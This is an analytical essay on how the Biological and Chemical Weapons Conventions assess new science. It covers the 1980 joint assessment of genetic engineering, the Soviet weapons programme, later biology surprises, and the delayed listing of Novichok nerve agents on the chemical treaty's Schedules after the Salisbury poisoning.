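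In August the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could collapse if the group found no agreement. He was still optimistic, but said that failure would put the members back where they were in 2021. Guthrie doubts that many states would then pay for four more years of talks. He has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might serve better, and he thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could provide a home for scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks. Even if the group agrees, the mechanism cannot start until the 2027 review conference adopts the text, unless the members call a special conference sooner. The 2027 conference will meet five years after the 2022 conference decided that the treaty needed scientific advice.

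## Judging significance: genetic engineering in 1980 and later surprises in biology

The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote a joint paper for the biological treaty's first review conference in 1980. It is the clearest recorded case of reviewers noticing the right technology but misjudging whether it mattered. The three countries put genetic engineering first among their five subjects when the field was only seven years old.

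A preparatory committee had asked for the paper in July 1979. *Biocontrol Agents and Plant Inoculants* (Whitby, 2005) recounts that experts from the three governments considered only major developments that directly affected how the treaty worked. Their paper is dated 6 February 1980, less than four weeks before the conference opened.

### Capability and incentive

The experts accepted that genetic engineering could make it easier to alter microbes for use as weapons. But they thought the resulting agents were "unlikely to have advantages over known natural agents" large enough to give anyone "compelling new motives for illegal production or military use" in the foreseeable future. The full sentence appears in the University of Bradford's *Development of the BTWC* (2024), a lecture on the treaty's history.

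That sentence makes a claim about capability, that engineered agents would be little better than natural ones, and a claim about incentive, that governments would therefore have no strong new reason to make them. Elsewhere, the experts wrote that developing fundamentally new agents or toxins would present "a problem of insurmountable complexity". The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of non-governmental organisations, quotes this passage and calls the paper's assessments somewhat optimistic (BWPP, 2004).

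The capability claim uses an odd threshold. A weapons programme doesn't need a fundamentally new organism, because it can alter one it already has, and the experts had conceded that genetic engineering could help with that. The wish for altered agents wasn't new either. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the US programme that ended in 1969 had used older methods to look for strains that could get past an enemy's medical defences. The US, one of the three governments, therefore knew from experience why a military might want them.

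The incentive claim also depends on the assumption that governments start weapons programmes after comparing the merits of the available agents. They may also start one because they fear a rival is ahead, or because scientists and officials at home want the money. Experts on microbes had no special knowledge of such motives.

The experts were just as relaxed about the other subjects. They noted that producing and spreading microbes that kill crop pests resembled biological warfare "in some basic respects", but concluded that the peaceful potential appeared to outweigh the risk. That potential is a good reason not to ban the technology, but it doesn't make it less useful to a weapons programme. Overall, the experts found that none of the developments appeared to change capabilities or incentives substantially.

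### What the Soviet Union was doing

The Soviet leadership already had its motive. Leitenberg writes that at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, it approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Biopreparat, a new and nominally civilian organisation, shared the work with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. Together they had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. The programme became illegal when the treaty came into force in March 1975, but it continued.

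Its purpose was to achieve through genetic engineering what older programmes had pursued by selecting natural strains. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist and one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, and Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons. In the late 1960s the programme was doing so badly that, according to one of its scientists, military commanders considered closing it. Soviet genetics was also still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had used Stalin's support to suppress it.

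Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov decided that the fastest way to catch up with Western biology was to promote the field to the leadership as a source of weapons. Ovchinnikov is credited with saying that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists named him as the programme's most influential advocate.

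Fear of the United States was another motive for the Soviet programme. Scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend KGB briefings, where they heard that the Americans still had an offensive programme. US agencies had spread that story to mislead Soviet intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* includes the suggestion that this campaign may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. Leitenberg, after interviewing some of the people involved, concluded that the campaign did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Soviet officials could act on any of these motives without proof that an engineered microbe would outperform a natural one.

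The Soviet record gives some support to the 1980 experts' doubts about capability. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them, but its stockpiles still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified, despite almost twenty years of well-funded work. Stockpiles are a late sign of progress, however, because a laboratory can have a working strain long before an army adopts it. The incentive claim has no such support, because one of the governments that signed up to it had been acting on the opposite view for eight years.

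### How the assessment changed

Sweden was already more worried in 1980, writing that genetic techniques could change existing agents and that the construction of new ones could not be ruled out. The views states submitted separately from the joint paper filled only four pages in the United Nations' *Views of States Parties on new scientific and technological developments* (1980), issued three days before the conference opened. Delegates then declared that the treaty's central ban had "proved sufficiently comprehensive" to cover recent developments and expressed no concern about the developments themselves.

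For the second conference, in September 1986, the three governments wrote separate papers and no longer held their joint position. The United Kingdom acknowledged that the rapid pace of development indicated "greater potential than was perhaps evident at the time". It also warned that genetic engineering offered much greater opportunities to make toxins in militarily useful quantities. Sweden strongly reinforced these points. The American contribution, the United Nations' *Background document on new scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention* (1986), is dated 8 September, the day the conference opened, which left delegates little time to study it. Their final declaration mentioned "apprehensions" about genetic engineering, whereas the first conference had mentioned none six and a half years earlier.

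By the third conference, in September 1991, the reversal was complete. The United Kingdom said that advances in biology had further increased the possibilities for making and using biological agents, whether natural or not. The United States wrote that confidence "has eroded" in the idea that technical problems make these weapons unattractive. Switzerland was blunter at the fourth conference, in its contribution to the United Nations' *Background Paper on New Scientific and Technological Developments Relevant to the Convention* (1996). It recalled that biological agents had seemed to have little military value in the early 1970s because they were unpredictable and hard to control, and said that scientists had since recognised genetic engineering as an ideal means of removing those drawbacks.

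The British and American papers of 1991 drew on new science, but by then both governments also knew that at least one state had found a sufficient motive. The director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory had defected to the United Kingdom in late October 1989, and British and American leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. The British paper of 1986 is better evidence of what the science alone could support, because it came three years before the defection.

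### Science, secrecy or interest

The obvious excuse for the 1980 paper is that the Soviet programme was secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had little intelligence on it during the 1970s. Zilinskas says the programme was more highly classified than even nuclear weapons, and that very few people on the Soviet General Staff knew of it while it was being expanded. The Soviet experts who worked on the 1980 paper may not have known of it either. *Izvestiya* ran the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived" when Boris Yeltsin banned the work in 1992.

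There were some grounds for suspicion, though. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, which lists that headline, also lists "Russians Pressed on Germ War", from the London press of 13 March 1980, during the first conference. That same month, the United States questioned Moscow about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which Yeltsin later blamed on the military. Secrecy also doesn't excuse the experts' confidence, because if the British and Americans couldn't see what other governments were doing, they were poorly placed to say what would motivate those governments.

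Scientific error explains only part of the failure. Although genetic engineering was young and nobody could have known how fast it would improve, Sweden interpreted the same published research more cautiously.

The governments' interests probably explain more. Whoever approved the text in Moscow had a weapons programme to protect, if they knew about it. Britain and the United States had given up their weapons, but they also had reasons to prefer a calm report. Leitenberg notes that American and Soviet negotiators had removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site inspection from the original British draft of the treaty. A finding that research was opening the way to better weapons would have drawn attention to both gaps at the treaty's first review. The joint paper needed the consent of all three governments, and none had reason to oppose a reassuring conclusion. This is an inference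 from the governments' positions and doesn't prove that anyone softened the science.

Interests have affected later reviews as well. Pearson points out in *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference* that states suspected of breaking the treaty take part in its review conferences and can dilute what the final declaration says about violations, as happened in 1996.

A panel of independent biologists would probably have assessed capability better, if only by writing about altered agents as carefully as about entirely new ones. After the Gulf War, the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, judged that genetic manipulation had made many new agents possible and that the danger had grown. But it had another decade of research to draw on, so its judgement can't show what it would have written in 1980. Biologists had interests too, since many of them were arguing against strict safety rules for genetic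 engineering in the late 1970s and had little reason to advertise its military uses.

Independent biologists would have known no more about secret programmes than the government experts did. To judge incentives, they would have needed colleagues who studied how states acquire weapons, or the willingness to write that they couldn't tell. An easier improvement at the time would have been for the three governments to print Sweden's doubts beside their own conclusion.

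### Five later surprises

Later advances in biology make a fairer test, because scientists announced them openly and reviewers did not have to uncover a secret programme.

Early in 2001, Australian researchers reported that a mousepox virus they had modified for peaceful research had unexpectedly killed mice that should have been resistant to it. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox. At the 1991 conference, Sweden had warned that methods for studying how microbes cause disease might also let someone deliberately change those mechanisms. Sweden had identified the general danger ten years earlier, but had not foreseen that a peaceful project might produce a more lethal virus by accident. In a September 2001 paper, it recognized that even inadvertent results could "play into the hands of those with malevolent aims". The conference that received the paper adjourned without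 a final declaration. When delegates reconvened in November 2002, they agreed to hold annual meetings on several topics, including codes of conduct for scientists.

In July 2002, a team in New York State announced that it had made infectious poliovirus from the virus's published genetic sequence, without a natural sample. The United Kingdom had noted in 1996 that the genetic sequences of some disease-causing microbes were on the internet, and that the options for a high-tech weapons programme had increased markedly. In 2001 the United States expected scientists to have completed more than 100 microbial genomes within two to four years. Both governments had seen that sequence data was accumulating, but in these passages neither warned that someone could soon use a published sequence to make a live virus. The poliovirus and mousepox results helped persuade the US government to set up a national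 advisory board on biosecurity in 2004.

Late in 2011, news spread that laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Governments had been warning about modified microbes since the 1980s, but none of the warnings that BWPP quotes from the conferences of 1980, 1991 and 2001 singled out transmissibility, the property that could allow a laboratory strain to cause a pandemic. On 20 December 2011, while the treaty's members were in Geneva for their seventh review conference, the American advisory board asked the authors and journals to leave out key details. Flu researchers paused such work for a year, the board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both studies were in print by June. In 2014 the US government suspended new funding for some such experiments.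 Scientists, journals and national authorities made these decisions, and the treaty's members had no part in them.

The genome-editing method CRISPR, published in 2012, lets researchers change DNA at a chosen place far more easily than before. In 1996 Switzerland had observed that genetic techniques were spreading and becoming accessible to less experienced scientists, which made weapons more likely to spread. Switzerland was right about the trend, but its observation could not have helped a government recognise CRISPR or judge when it would arrive. Treaty members put genome editing on the agenda of an expert meeting in August 2018, six years after CRISPR was published.

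Horsepox was the best anticipated of the five. In July 2017 the public learned that a Canadian team had built this relative of the smallpox virus from its published sequence. The poliovirus result had already shown that a virus could be made this way. In November 2011 China had raised the chemical synthesis of genomes and man-made pathogens in a paper that the United Nations circulated for the seventh review conference. In September 2015, 72 participants from 30 countries met in Warsaw to prepare for the eighth, and the Royal Society's report of that meeting lists new ways to acquire pathogens among future risks. Governments knew about the technique but not which virus would be next or when to act, so this is a partial hit. The team published its work in January 2018, after a dispute over whether it should. Companies and governments have since handled the screening of DNA orders outside the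 treaty.

| Advance | Earlier warning in a treaty review | Verdict | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | Sweden, 1991: research on disease could permit deliberate changes to microbes | Miss: right danger, but no thought of accidents | Sweden raised it in 2001; codes of conduct joined the agenda in 2002 |
| Poliovirus, 2002 | United Kingdom, 1996: genetic sequences are on the internet | Miss: saw the data, not the use | US advisory board, 2004 |
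| Bird flu, 2011–12 | Several states, from the 1980s: microbes can be modified | Miss: too general | Year-long research pause; US funding suspension, 2014 |
| Genome editing, 2012 | Switzerland, 1996: techniques are reaching less experienced people | Miss: right trend, no tool or date | Treaty expert meeting, 2018 |
| Horsepox, 2017 | China, 2011: genomes can be made chemically | Partial hit: right technique | Publication in 2018; no treaty measure |

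These verdicts apply only to the arrival of each capability, since no known attack has used any of the five. The vague warnings had some value. Sweden had been writing about altered microbes for two decades, which may be why it could explain within months how an Australian mouse experiment mattered to a weapons treaty.

### What the general ban does and does not answer

Defenders of the treaty reply that its ban covered these advances whether or not anyone had predicted them. *Relevant Scientific and Technological Developments for the First CWC Review Conference* (Pearson, 2002) describes the ban as covering all agents and toxins, "past, present and future".

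This is legally correct. The treaty already banned engineered weapons without amendment, and in 1986 delegates confirmed that the ban covered both natural and artificially created agents. Pearson adds that the science papers have no formal link to the final declaration, which he thinks is right. A mistaken paper like the one from 1980 therefore could not narrow the ban. Governments have still had to restate its scope from time to time. In 2006 the Netherlands worried that microscopic machines built of DNA and protein might be too artificial for the ban to cover. Delegates that year declared that it applied to all relevant developments in the life sciences and other fields.

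But the Soviet programme was illegal from the day the treaty came into force, and it lasted at least another 17 years. The breadth of the ban did not help other governments find the programme or prepare defences against what it might produce.

The reply is even less useful for the five later advances, because the scientists behind them were doing peaceful research, which the treaty allows. The ban would apply to anyone who turned their results into a weapon, but it doesn't help laboratories decide whether to attempt such experiments or journals decide whether to publish them. The University of Bradford lecture quotes a proposal by Nicholas Sims, a scholar of the treaty, that members return to the wording of the early British drafts and forbid research aimed at producing weapons. Researchers would then have to show that their work was legitimate. Sims admitted that it would still be unclear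 when a line of research crossed the threshold.

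## The nerve agents that were reported but not listed

The reviewers who misjudged genetic engineering in 1980 could read published research, but the research on the nerve agents known as Novichoks was secret. A chemist who had worked in the programme made it public in the early 1990s and described the agents in a book in 2008. The OPCW's scientific board looked at the claims and concluded that it could not assess them. Some governments probably could have, but they did not say what they knew. The chemical treaty's Schedules did not include the agents until 2020, two years after someone used one in an English town.

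### A secret and a trial

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", is the name for several families of nerve agents. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) traces them to a Soviet programme called Foliant. According to former weapons scientists, the work began in the 1970s at Shikhany, the main Soviet centre for chemical weapons research. Vil Mirzayanov, an analytical chemist in the programme, became its best-known whistleblower.

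Russia tried Mirzayanov in 1993 for revealing state secrets. Proekt, a Russian investigative outlet, quotes a letter from that April in which the head of the General Staff complained about the early release of information on weapons facilities and what they did. In 2018 the Russian Foreign Ministry said several times that Novichok did not exist. That denial is hard to reconcile with the trial, because prosecutors have little reason to charge someone with leaking a secret he made up, though the trial doesn't prove that Mirzayanov was right about the chemistry.

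The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, left these agents off its Schedules. For years afterwards, outsiders knew little more than the agents' name. Mirzayanov's first publications left out the formulas, which he published only in his 2008 memoir, *State Secrets*. The memoir gave the OPCW something specific to examine.

### The board's standard of proof

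The SAB considered the subject in April 2011. The Russian Federation's *Aide Memoire on Enhancement of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018) reproduces a passage from its report. In it, the SAB noted that the subject was attracting attention, particularly among non-governmental organisations, although very little information was public. It also mentioned the claim that some Novichoks were more toxic than VX, one of the most potent nerve agents known.

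In its report for the 2013 review conference, finished in October 2012, the board wrote that it had "insufficient peer reviewed scientific information in order to perform a technical assessment" (OPCW). No peer-reviewed work had confirmed the agents' existence or properties, so the board said it could not comment further. Its chairman, Stefan Mogl of the Spiez laboratory, told governments the same in March 2013. He added that the board had not recommended a review of the Schedules, though some observers wanted one (OPCW).

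The published claims fell well short of this standard. Kelle, an OPCW official from 2013 to 2019, reviews them in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. Publications disagreed about which chemicals the name referred to. Patents for antidotes and protective equipment mentioned Novichoks only in long lists of agents that the invention might work against. There were no verifiable data on how toxic the agents were, how to detect them or how to treat a victim. In 2016 scientists at one of the OPCW's partner laboratories published measurements of a substance they called a Novichok, but without records or samples from the Soviet programme, readers could not confirm that it had worked on the substance.

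Peer review works well for open science, but hardly anyone is both able and willing to write a paper about a secret weapon. The people who made the agents were bound by secrecy laws, as Mirzayanov had found out, and foreign laboratories that studied them had good reason not to publish how to make them. The lack of peer-reviewed papers was therefore weak evidence that the agents didn't exist. The board didn't claim otherwise, and its statement was honest, but it gave governments no reason to act.

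In the same 2012 report, the board handled thin evidence more usefully when it discussed incapacitants, chemicals meant to knock people out, which some police forces might want to use. It said it needed technical information about specific candidates before it could take the discussion further, but it still recommended that the OPCW start developing methods to detect such chemicals, collect reference data and invite members' laboratories to help. It made no such recommendation about Novichoks. The board had some reason to treat the two differently, since the incapacitants came from drug research in the open literature and laboratories knew roughly what to measure. Still, asking governments to share their information in confidence would have taken the board very little effort.

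One piece of its general advice did fit later events. Inspectors had to send samples to outside laboratories to analyse toxic chemicals not listed in the Schedules, and the board called this a weakness in detecting the return of chemical weapons. Mogl urged governments to prepare for cases where the evidence pointed to an attack but nobody could find a listed chemical.

The OPCW's *Response by the Director-General to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2013) does not name Novichoks. The Director-General promised to keep monitoring new and unlisted toxic chemicals, and agreed that his staff needed analytical data on the relevant ones. He noted that the same point appeared in the replies to the board's two previous five-yearly reports.

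### What governments knew and did not share

Costanzi and Koblentz write that Western governments knew about Foliant and the Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to put the agents on the Schedules, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new class of weapon to others. They cite no document for this. The Russian government, which disagrees with Western governments about nearly everything else in the case, also says that some governments knew, but it gives a different reason for their silence. It wrote in its 2018 memorandum that some of these chemicals were already known in the early 1990s, and that the states that knew of them did not act because changing the text might have delayed the treaty.

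Leaked American diplomatic cables provide some evidence of how the United States responded to the memoir in 2009, when it was new. The partisan blog Moon of Alabama (2018) dates several meetings at which the book came up to March and April of that year, and concludes that the United States and Britain tried to suppress discussion of it. The text of one cable, reproduced in the blog's *Various Secrecy Issues* (2011), is better evidence than that conclusion. In it, the State Department instructs a delegation to the Australia Group, where governments coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, to report any mention of the book and avoid starting a conversation about it. If somebody else raised it, the delegates were to "express a lack of familiarity with the issue" and suggest that it was "best left to experts in capitals".

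If the text is genuine, it shows that the State Department did not want the book discussed in that forum and wanted to know who brought it up. The reason has to be inferred. American officials may have wanted to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, to protect their sources, or to avoid questions about their own research. The instruction to appear unfamiliar with the subject suggests that somebody in Washington knew about it, but not how much they knew or whether they thought Mirzayanov was right.

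The instructions also don't show that anyone misled the SAB, which is a different body from the Australia Group. Russia says the United States sent the book to the OPCW in 2009. If so, the United States shared the public claim with the OPCW but, as far as the public record shows, gave the SAB nothing it could use to check the claim.

### Salisbury and the board's second answer

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury. Nine days later, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was very probably implicated, either deliberately or because it had lost control of its own materials. Russia rejected the accusation. At Britain's request, an OPCW team collected its own samples and sent them to OPCW-certified laboratories, which identified the same chemical as the British had. In its public summary, the OPCW called it only a "toxic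 chemical".

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, soon disputed the identification, claiming that the laboratory at Spiez had also found traces of BZ, an incapacitant from Western arsenals. According to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018), the Director-General replied that OPCW staff had put an ingredient of BZ in a control sample to test the laboratories, and that it had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury.

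On 2 May the Director-General asked the board for advice on new types of nerve agents and asked member states for information. The board replied on 3 July. Three days earlier, two people in the nearby town of Amesbury had fallen ill after finding a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, later died.

The OPCW did not release the board's reply, but Kelle describes its main points. The board still could not verify the published claims about Novichoks. It nevertheless recommended that members consider whether to add new nerve agents to the Schedules, and that the OPCW and its laboratories learn to detect them and protect people from them. It also urged governments to share information without helping anyone make the agents.

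The open literature on these agents was not much better in 2018 than in 2012. The main change was that somebody had used one of them and laboratories had identified it.

Only Russia publicly acknowledged answering the Director-General's request. It sent scientific papers and patents, many of which it had already cited to suggest that Western countries might have invented the agents. Other governments may have replied privately, but if they did, their information was not enough for the board to carry out its recommendations.

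### Russia's case

Russia says it declared all its chemical weapons in 1997, destroyed them under inspection and had nothing to do with the Salisbury poisoning. It describes Mirzayanov as a technical support worker without real knowledge, who left for the United States and needed money. According to Russia's 2018 memorandum, a US Army laboratory had put data on the Salisbury agent in an American reference database by 1998 and later gave Mirzayanov the formula. The Russian Foreign Ministry says about 20 Western states have researched such agents since the mid-1990s. Russia concludes from this that many laboratories could have made the poison and that no chemical trace could identify the country responsible.

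Kelle found that the papers and patents Russia cited could not support the claim that other countries invented Novichoks. The database entry, if Russia describes it correctly, would show that an American laboratory had the agent by 1998. That would strengthen the case that the United States knew more than it told the OPCW. But it would not show where the agent came from, and Russia had prosecuted Mirzayanov five years before the date of that entry.

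One of Russia's complaints was that none of the countries that had studied these chemicals had proposed adding them to the Schedules. Any member of the treaty may propose an addition, but for more than twenty years these countries did not. By its own account, however, Russia had known of some of the chemicals since the early 1990s and could have proposed them too.

### Two proposals and one gavel stroke

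Several governments, including Russia, called for an amendment in April 2018. They wanted the OPCW's staff to prepare it, apparently not realising that a member state had to submit a formal proposal first. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted one on 16 October. It proposed to list two families of agents that Mirzayanov had described, one of which included the Salisbury agent.

The definitions of the two families were so broad that Kelle estimates they cover at least 300 billion theoretically possible chemicals. The breadth allowed for uncertainty about which members of the families someone might use. Russia objected that some of the chemicals might not be very toxic, and that two families might still be too few.

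Russia submitted its own five-part proposal on 30 November. Two parts covered much narrower versions of the same families, and a third added a single agent that Mirzayanov had also described. The fourth covered an unrelated class of chemicals that the United States had studied for weapons during the Cold War but never weaponized. The fifth covered a group that some reference books had presented as Novichoks.

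The Executive Council approved the joint proposal in January 2019. Russia distanced itself from the consensus but did not block it. In February the Council rejected the Russian package, largely because the OPCW's staff had judged that the group from the reference books did not meet the criteria for the strictest Schedule. Russia then objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the annual conference of all members. Russia wanted to merge them, but the joint proposal's three sponsors refused. In September Russia dropped the disputed group from its package. On 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus, the first time the members had changed the Schedules.

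Sources differ on when the changes took effect. Kelle gives 20 June 2020, but OPCW (2019) set the date at 7 June, 180 days after the Director-General notified the members. *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), also gives 7 June. The changes took effect 27 months after the attack on the Skripals and more than eleven years after Mirzayanov's book.

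The delay may have deprived inspectors of some information. Members must declare facilities that work with the newly listed agents, but not ones they have already dismantled. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused it, Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany. Costanzi and Koblentz pointed out that if Russia demolished it before June 2020, it would never have to declare the site under the new rules.

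### An unlisted relative

In August 2020, less than three months after the change, someone poisoned Alexei Navalny. He survived, and Germany, where he was treated, asked the OPCW for help. The organisation's laboratories found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself on any Schedule. In April, Costanzi and Koblentz had warned that the amendment left gaps. They had recommended adding the rest of one family and a second family from Mirzayanov's book, so that nobody could get around the list by using a close relative of a listed agent.

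The general purpose criterion banned the attack anyway, but did not settle who was responsible. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other members asked Russia four questions. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's view, did not address the questions. Fifty-five states repeated the request in November.

Listing led to some technical progress. In 2021 and 2022 the Executive Council approved data on some of the new agents for the database that inspectors use to identify chemicals. Researchers also published more, and health authorities wrote guidance for emergency staff. But in February 2023, nearly five years after Salisbury, the board reported a shortage of information that still covered most of what a laboratory or hospital would need. The amendment required members to declare certain activities but not to share what they knew about the agents. The board asked members for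 data on toxicity, signs of exposure in people and plants, medical treatments, the performance of protective equipment, and how to identify the agents and their breakdown products (OPCW). It also suggested workshops to encourage sharing.

### The costs of waiting and of acting on rumour

The board failed to warn governments of the Salisbury attack. It had seen the name seven years earlier but gave them nothing to act on, though Mogl's advice to prepare for an unlisted agent deserves partial credit. The board had found the claim and was right that it could not verify it, so the failure was not mainly one of scanning or scientific judgement. It was relying on evidence that the people with knowledge had strong reasons not to provide. A body that waits for verified, open evidence will be late in every such case, however good its scientists are.

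Lowering the standard also has drawbacks. Mirzayanov was right that the Salisbury agent's family existed, but Costanzi and Koblentz note that later computer studies do not agree with the very high toxicity he reported. The group that Russia had to drop came from published reference books, and a board willing to list whatever such books called a Novichok might have recommended it. Potential weapon makers can also learn from an official listing which rumours are true. This was probably a weaker reason for silence after 2008, when anyone could buy Mirzayanov's book, but readers still couldn't be sure which of the competing published accounts to believe.

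Listing the chemicals would have placed little burden on industry, at least. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019) records that the organisation's staff knew of no commercial use for any of the proposed chemicals and expected little change in what companies had to declare. Australian officials consulted industry and found no past or present interest in them. Mistakenly listing a chemical that factories use by the tonne would be far more burdensome, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence for that than for listing a suspected weapon with no other known purpose.

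The board also had options short of listing the agents. In 2012 it could have written that the claims were unproven but serious, and asked governments that knew more to brief the OPCW in confidence. The governments might have refused, but laboratories could still have started preparing to identify unfamiliar nerve agents without anyone settling whether Mirzayanov was telling the truth or accusing Russia.

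## Lists, general bans and quantity limits as thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention banned the hostile use of the Salisbury nerve agent from the start, but its Schedules did not list the agent until 2020. The general ban and the Schedules are separate kinds of threshold, and nuclear safeguards use a third, the significant quantity.

### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes, other biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and even then their types and quantities must be consistent with those purposes. Pearson calls both passages the general purpose criterion. Their emphasis differs slightly,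 because a biological agent's status depends on whether a peaceful justification exists, while a chemical's depends on what its owner intends, with the type and amount serving as a check on the owner's stated intent.

The chemical treaty defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. This definition covers many ordinary substances. Chlorine, for example, is used to purify drinking water and is not on any Schedule, but a bomb filled with it is a chemical weapon.

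Members of the biological treaty have restated the scope of their ban several times. In 1991 they added that it covered "altered" agents, and in 1996 that it also covered components of agents. Pearson (2001), in *New Scientific and Technological Developments of Relevance to the Fifth Review Conference*, explains that review conferences cannot change the prohibitions. They can only record, by consensus, what the members understand them to mean, which makes it harder to claim that new science falls outside the ban.

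The same declarations also named the fields of science that worried the members. They listed three fields in 1986 and five in 1996. In 2001, 49 people from 19 countries met in Prague to suggest wording for the next conference. They began by adding candidates to the list, including neuroscience, bioinformatics, the study of proteins and the biological control of pests. They then realised that an ever longer list could become impracticable, so they preferred the broad term "life sciences", followed by a sentence giving recent developments as examples. The members adopted similarly broad language in 2006.

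Even a well-worded criterion gives an inspector very little help in deciding where to go, because chemical plants, hospitals and university laboratories worldwide handle toxic substances for peaceful reasons. An inspector can test part of the criterion by comparing the amount on site with the stated use. If a plant makes far more of a poison than its customers buy, its managers need to explain the excess. But someone must first choose that plant and have records of what it makes. The biological treaty has no inspectors and no list of agents that members must declare, so its members have little except the criterion to guide them.

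### What gets a chemical onto a Schedule

The chemical treaty's Annex on Chemicals sorts substances by how useful they would be for weapons and how much ordinary industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains what Kelle describes as the most toxic chemicals known to have been developed, produced, stockpiled or used for chemical warfare, along with the key ingredients for the final stage of their production. To qualify, a chemical should also have little or no peaceful use. A close relative of a listed chemical can qualify if it has comparable properties, even if nobody has used it as a weapon.

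Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk, as poisons or as ingredients for them, but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics.

The rules are looser for chemicals with wider peaceful use, so the thresholds reflect the burden on industry as well as the danger. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A plant that works with a Schedule 2 chemical must report it once the amount reaches 1 kg, 100 kg or one tonne a year, depending on the chemical. Schedule 3 reporting starts at 30 tonnes a year, and routine inspections start at 200 tonnes.

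Some entries name a single chemical, and others describe a whole family with no theoretical limit to its size. Kelle found that some of the chemicals governments proposed for Schedule 1 after the Salisbury attack were already on Schedule 2 because they fit a family listed there. (If a chemical fits both, the Schedule 1 rules apply.) A chemist can usually work out whether a substance belongs to a family, but Kelle thinks this is impractical for many of the officials who have to enforce the treaty. Researchers have proposed software to do the matching, but someone would still have to make it usable for non-chemists, and the treaty's members would need to agree on how to evaluate it.

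Any member may propose a change to the Schedules. The Director-General evaluates the proposal, and the Executive Council has 90 days from receiving it to make a recommendation. Members then have another 90 days to object. If nobody does, a recommended change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. The process can take about a year even when nobody objects. A single objection sends the matter to the conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus, so one government can delay a listing but can't veto it.

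### When officials treat the list as the ban

The general ban is meant to determine what counts as a weapon, and the Schedules to direct routine declarations and inspections to the chemicals most likely to become one. To cover cases the Schedules miss, the treaty also requires members to declare plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. Any member can also request a challenge inspection on another's territory if it suspects a violation.

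Critics of lists fear that this division will not last. A customs officer or licensing clerk can look up a chemical's name but has no practical way to check its intended use. Budgets, training and reference data then focus on the listed chemicals, and people forget that the ban is wider. Kelle considers the Schedules useful for verification but argues that no list will ever be complete, citing the unlisted agent that poisoned Alexei Navalny in 2020. He wanted the 2023 review conference to reaffirm and clarify the general purpose criterion.

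The debate after Salisbury gives this argument some support. Italy told the Executive Council that an unlisted family of nerve agents was a "worrying challenge" to the treaty's verification system. Guatemala asked whether the attack might lead members to amend the list. The general ban already covered the agent, but both governments were thinking about the Schedules within weeks, with good reason, because listing would bring declarations and inspections that the ban alone did not.

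The argument is weak as a claim about the law. Russia denied responsibility for the Salisbury attack, but it did not argue that an unlisted poison was allowed. The harm is practical, because inspectors had little reference data on unlisted agents, and challenge inspections, the tool best suited to such cases, are politically difficult to use. In 2021, 45 members questioned Russia about the Navalny poisoning but did not request a challenge inspection in the months that followed, though they could have. Kelle doubts that an inspection would have proved who was responsible, and is certain that it would have divided the members further. If governments hesitate to request challenge inspections even after a poisoning, most checking will continue to follow the list.

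### Sorting irritants by explicit criteria

A list is easier to defend when outsiders can see why each item is on it, as in the SAB's review of irritant chemicals. Many police forces use tear gas and other riot control agents. The treaty permits this but bans their use as a method of warfare, and it requires members to declare which ones they hold for riot control. It defines a riot control agent as a chemical that is not on a Schedule and that rapidly produces irritation or disabling effects which disappear within a short time after exposure (Pitschmann, 2014, *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*).

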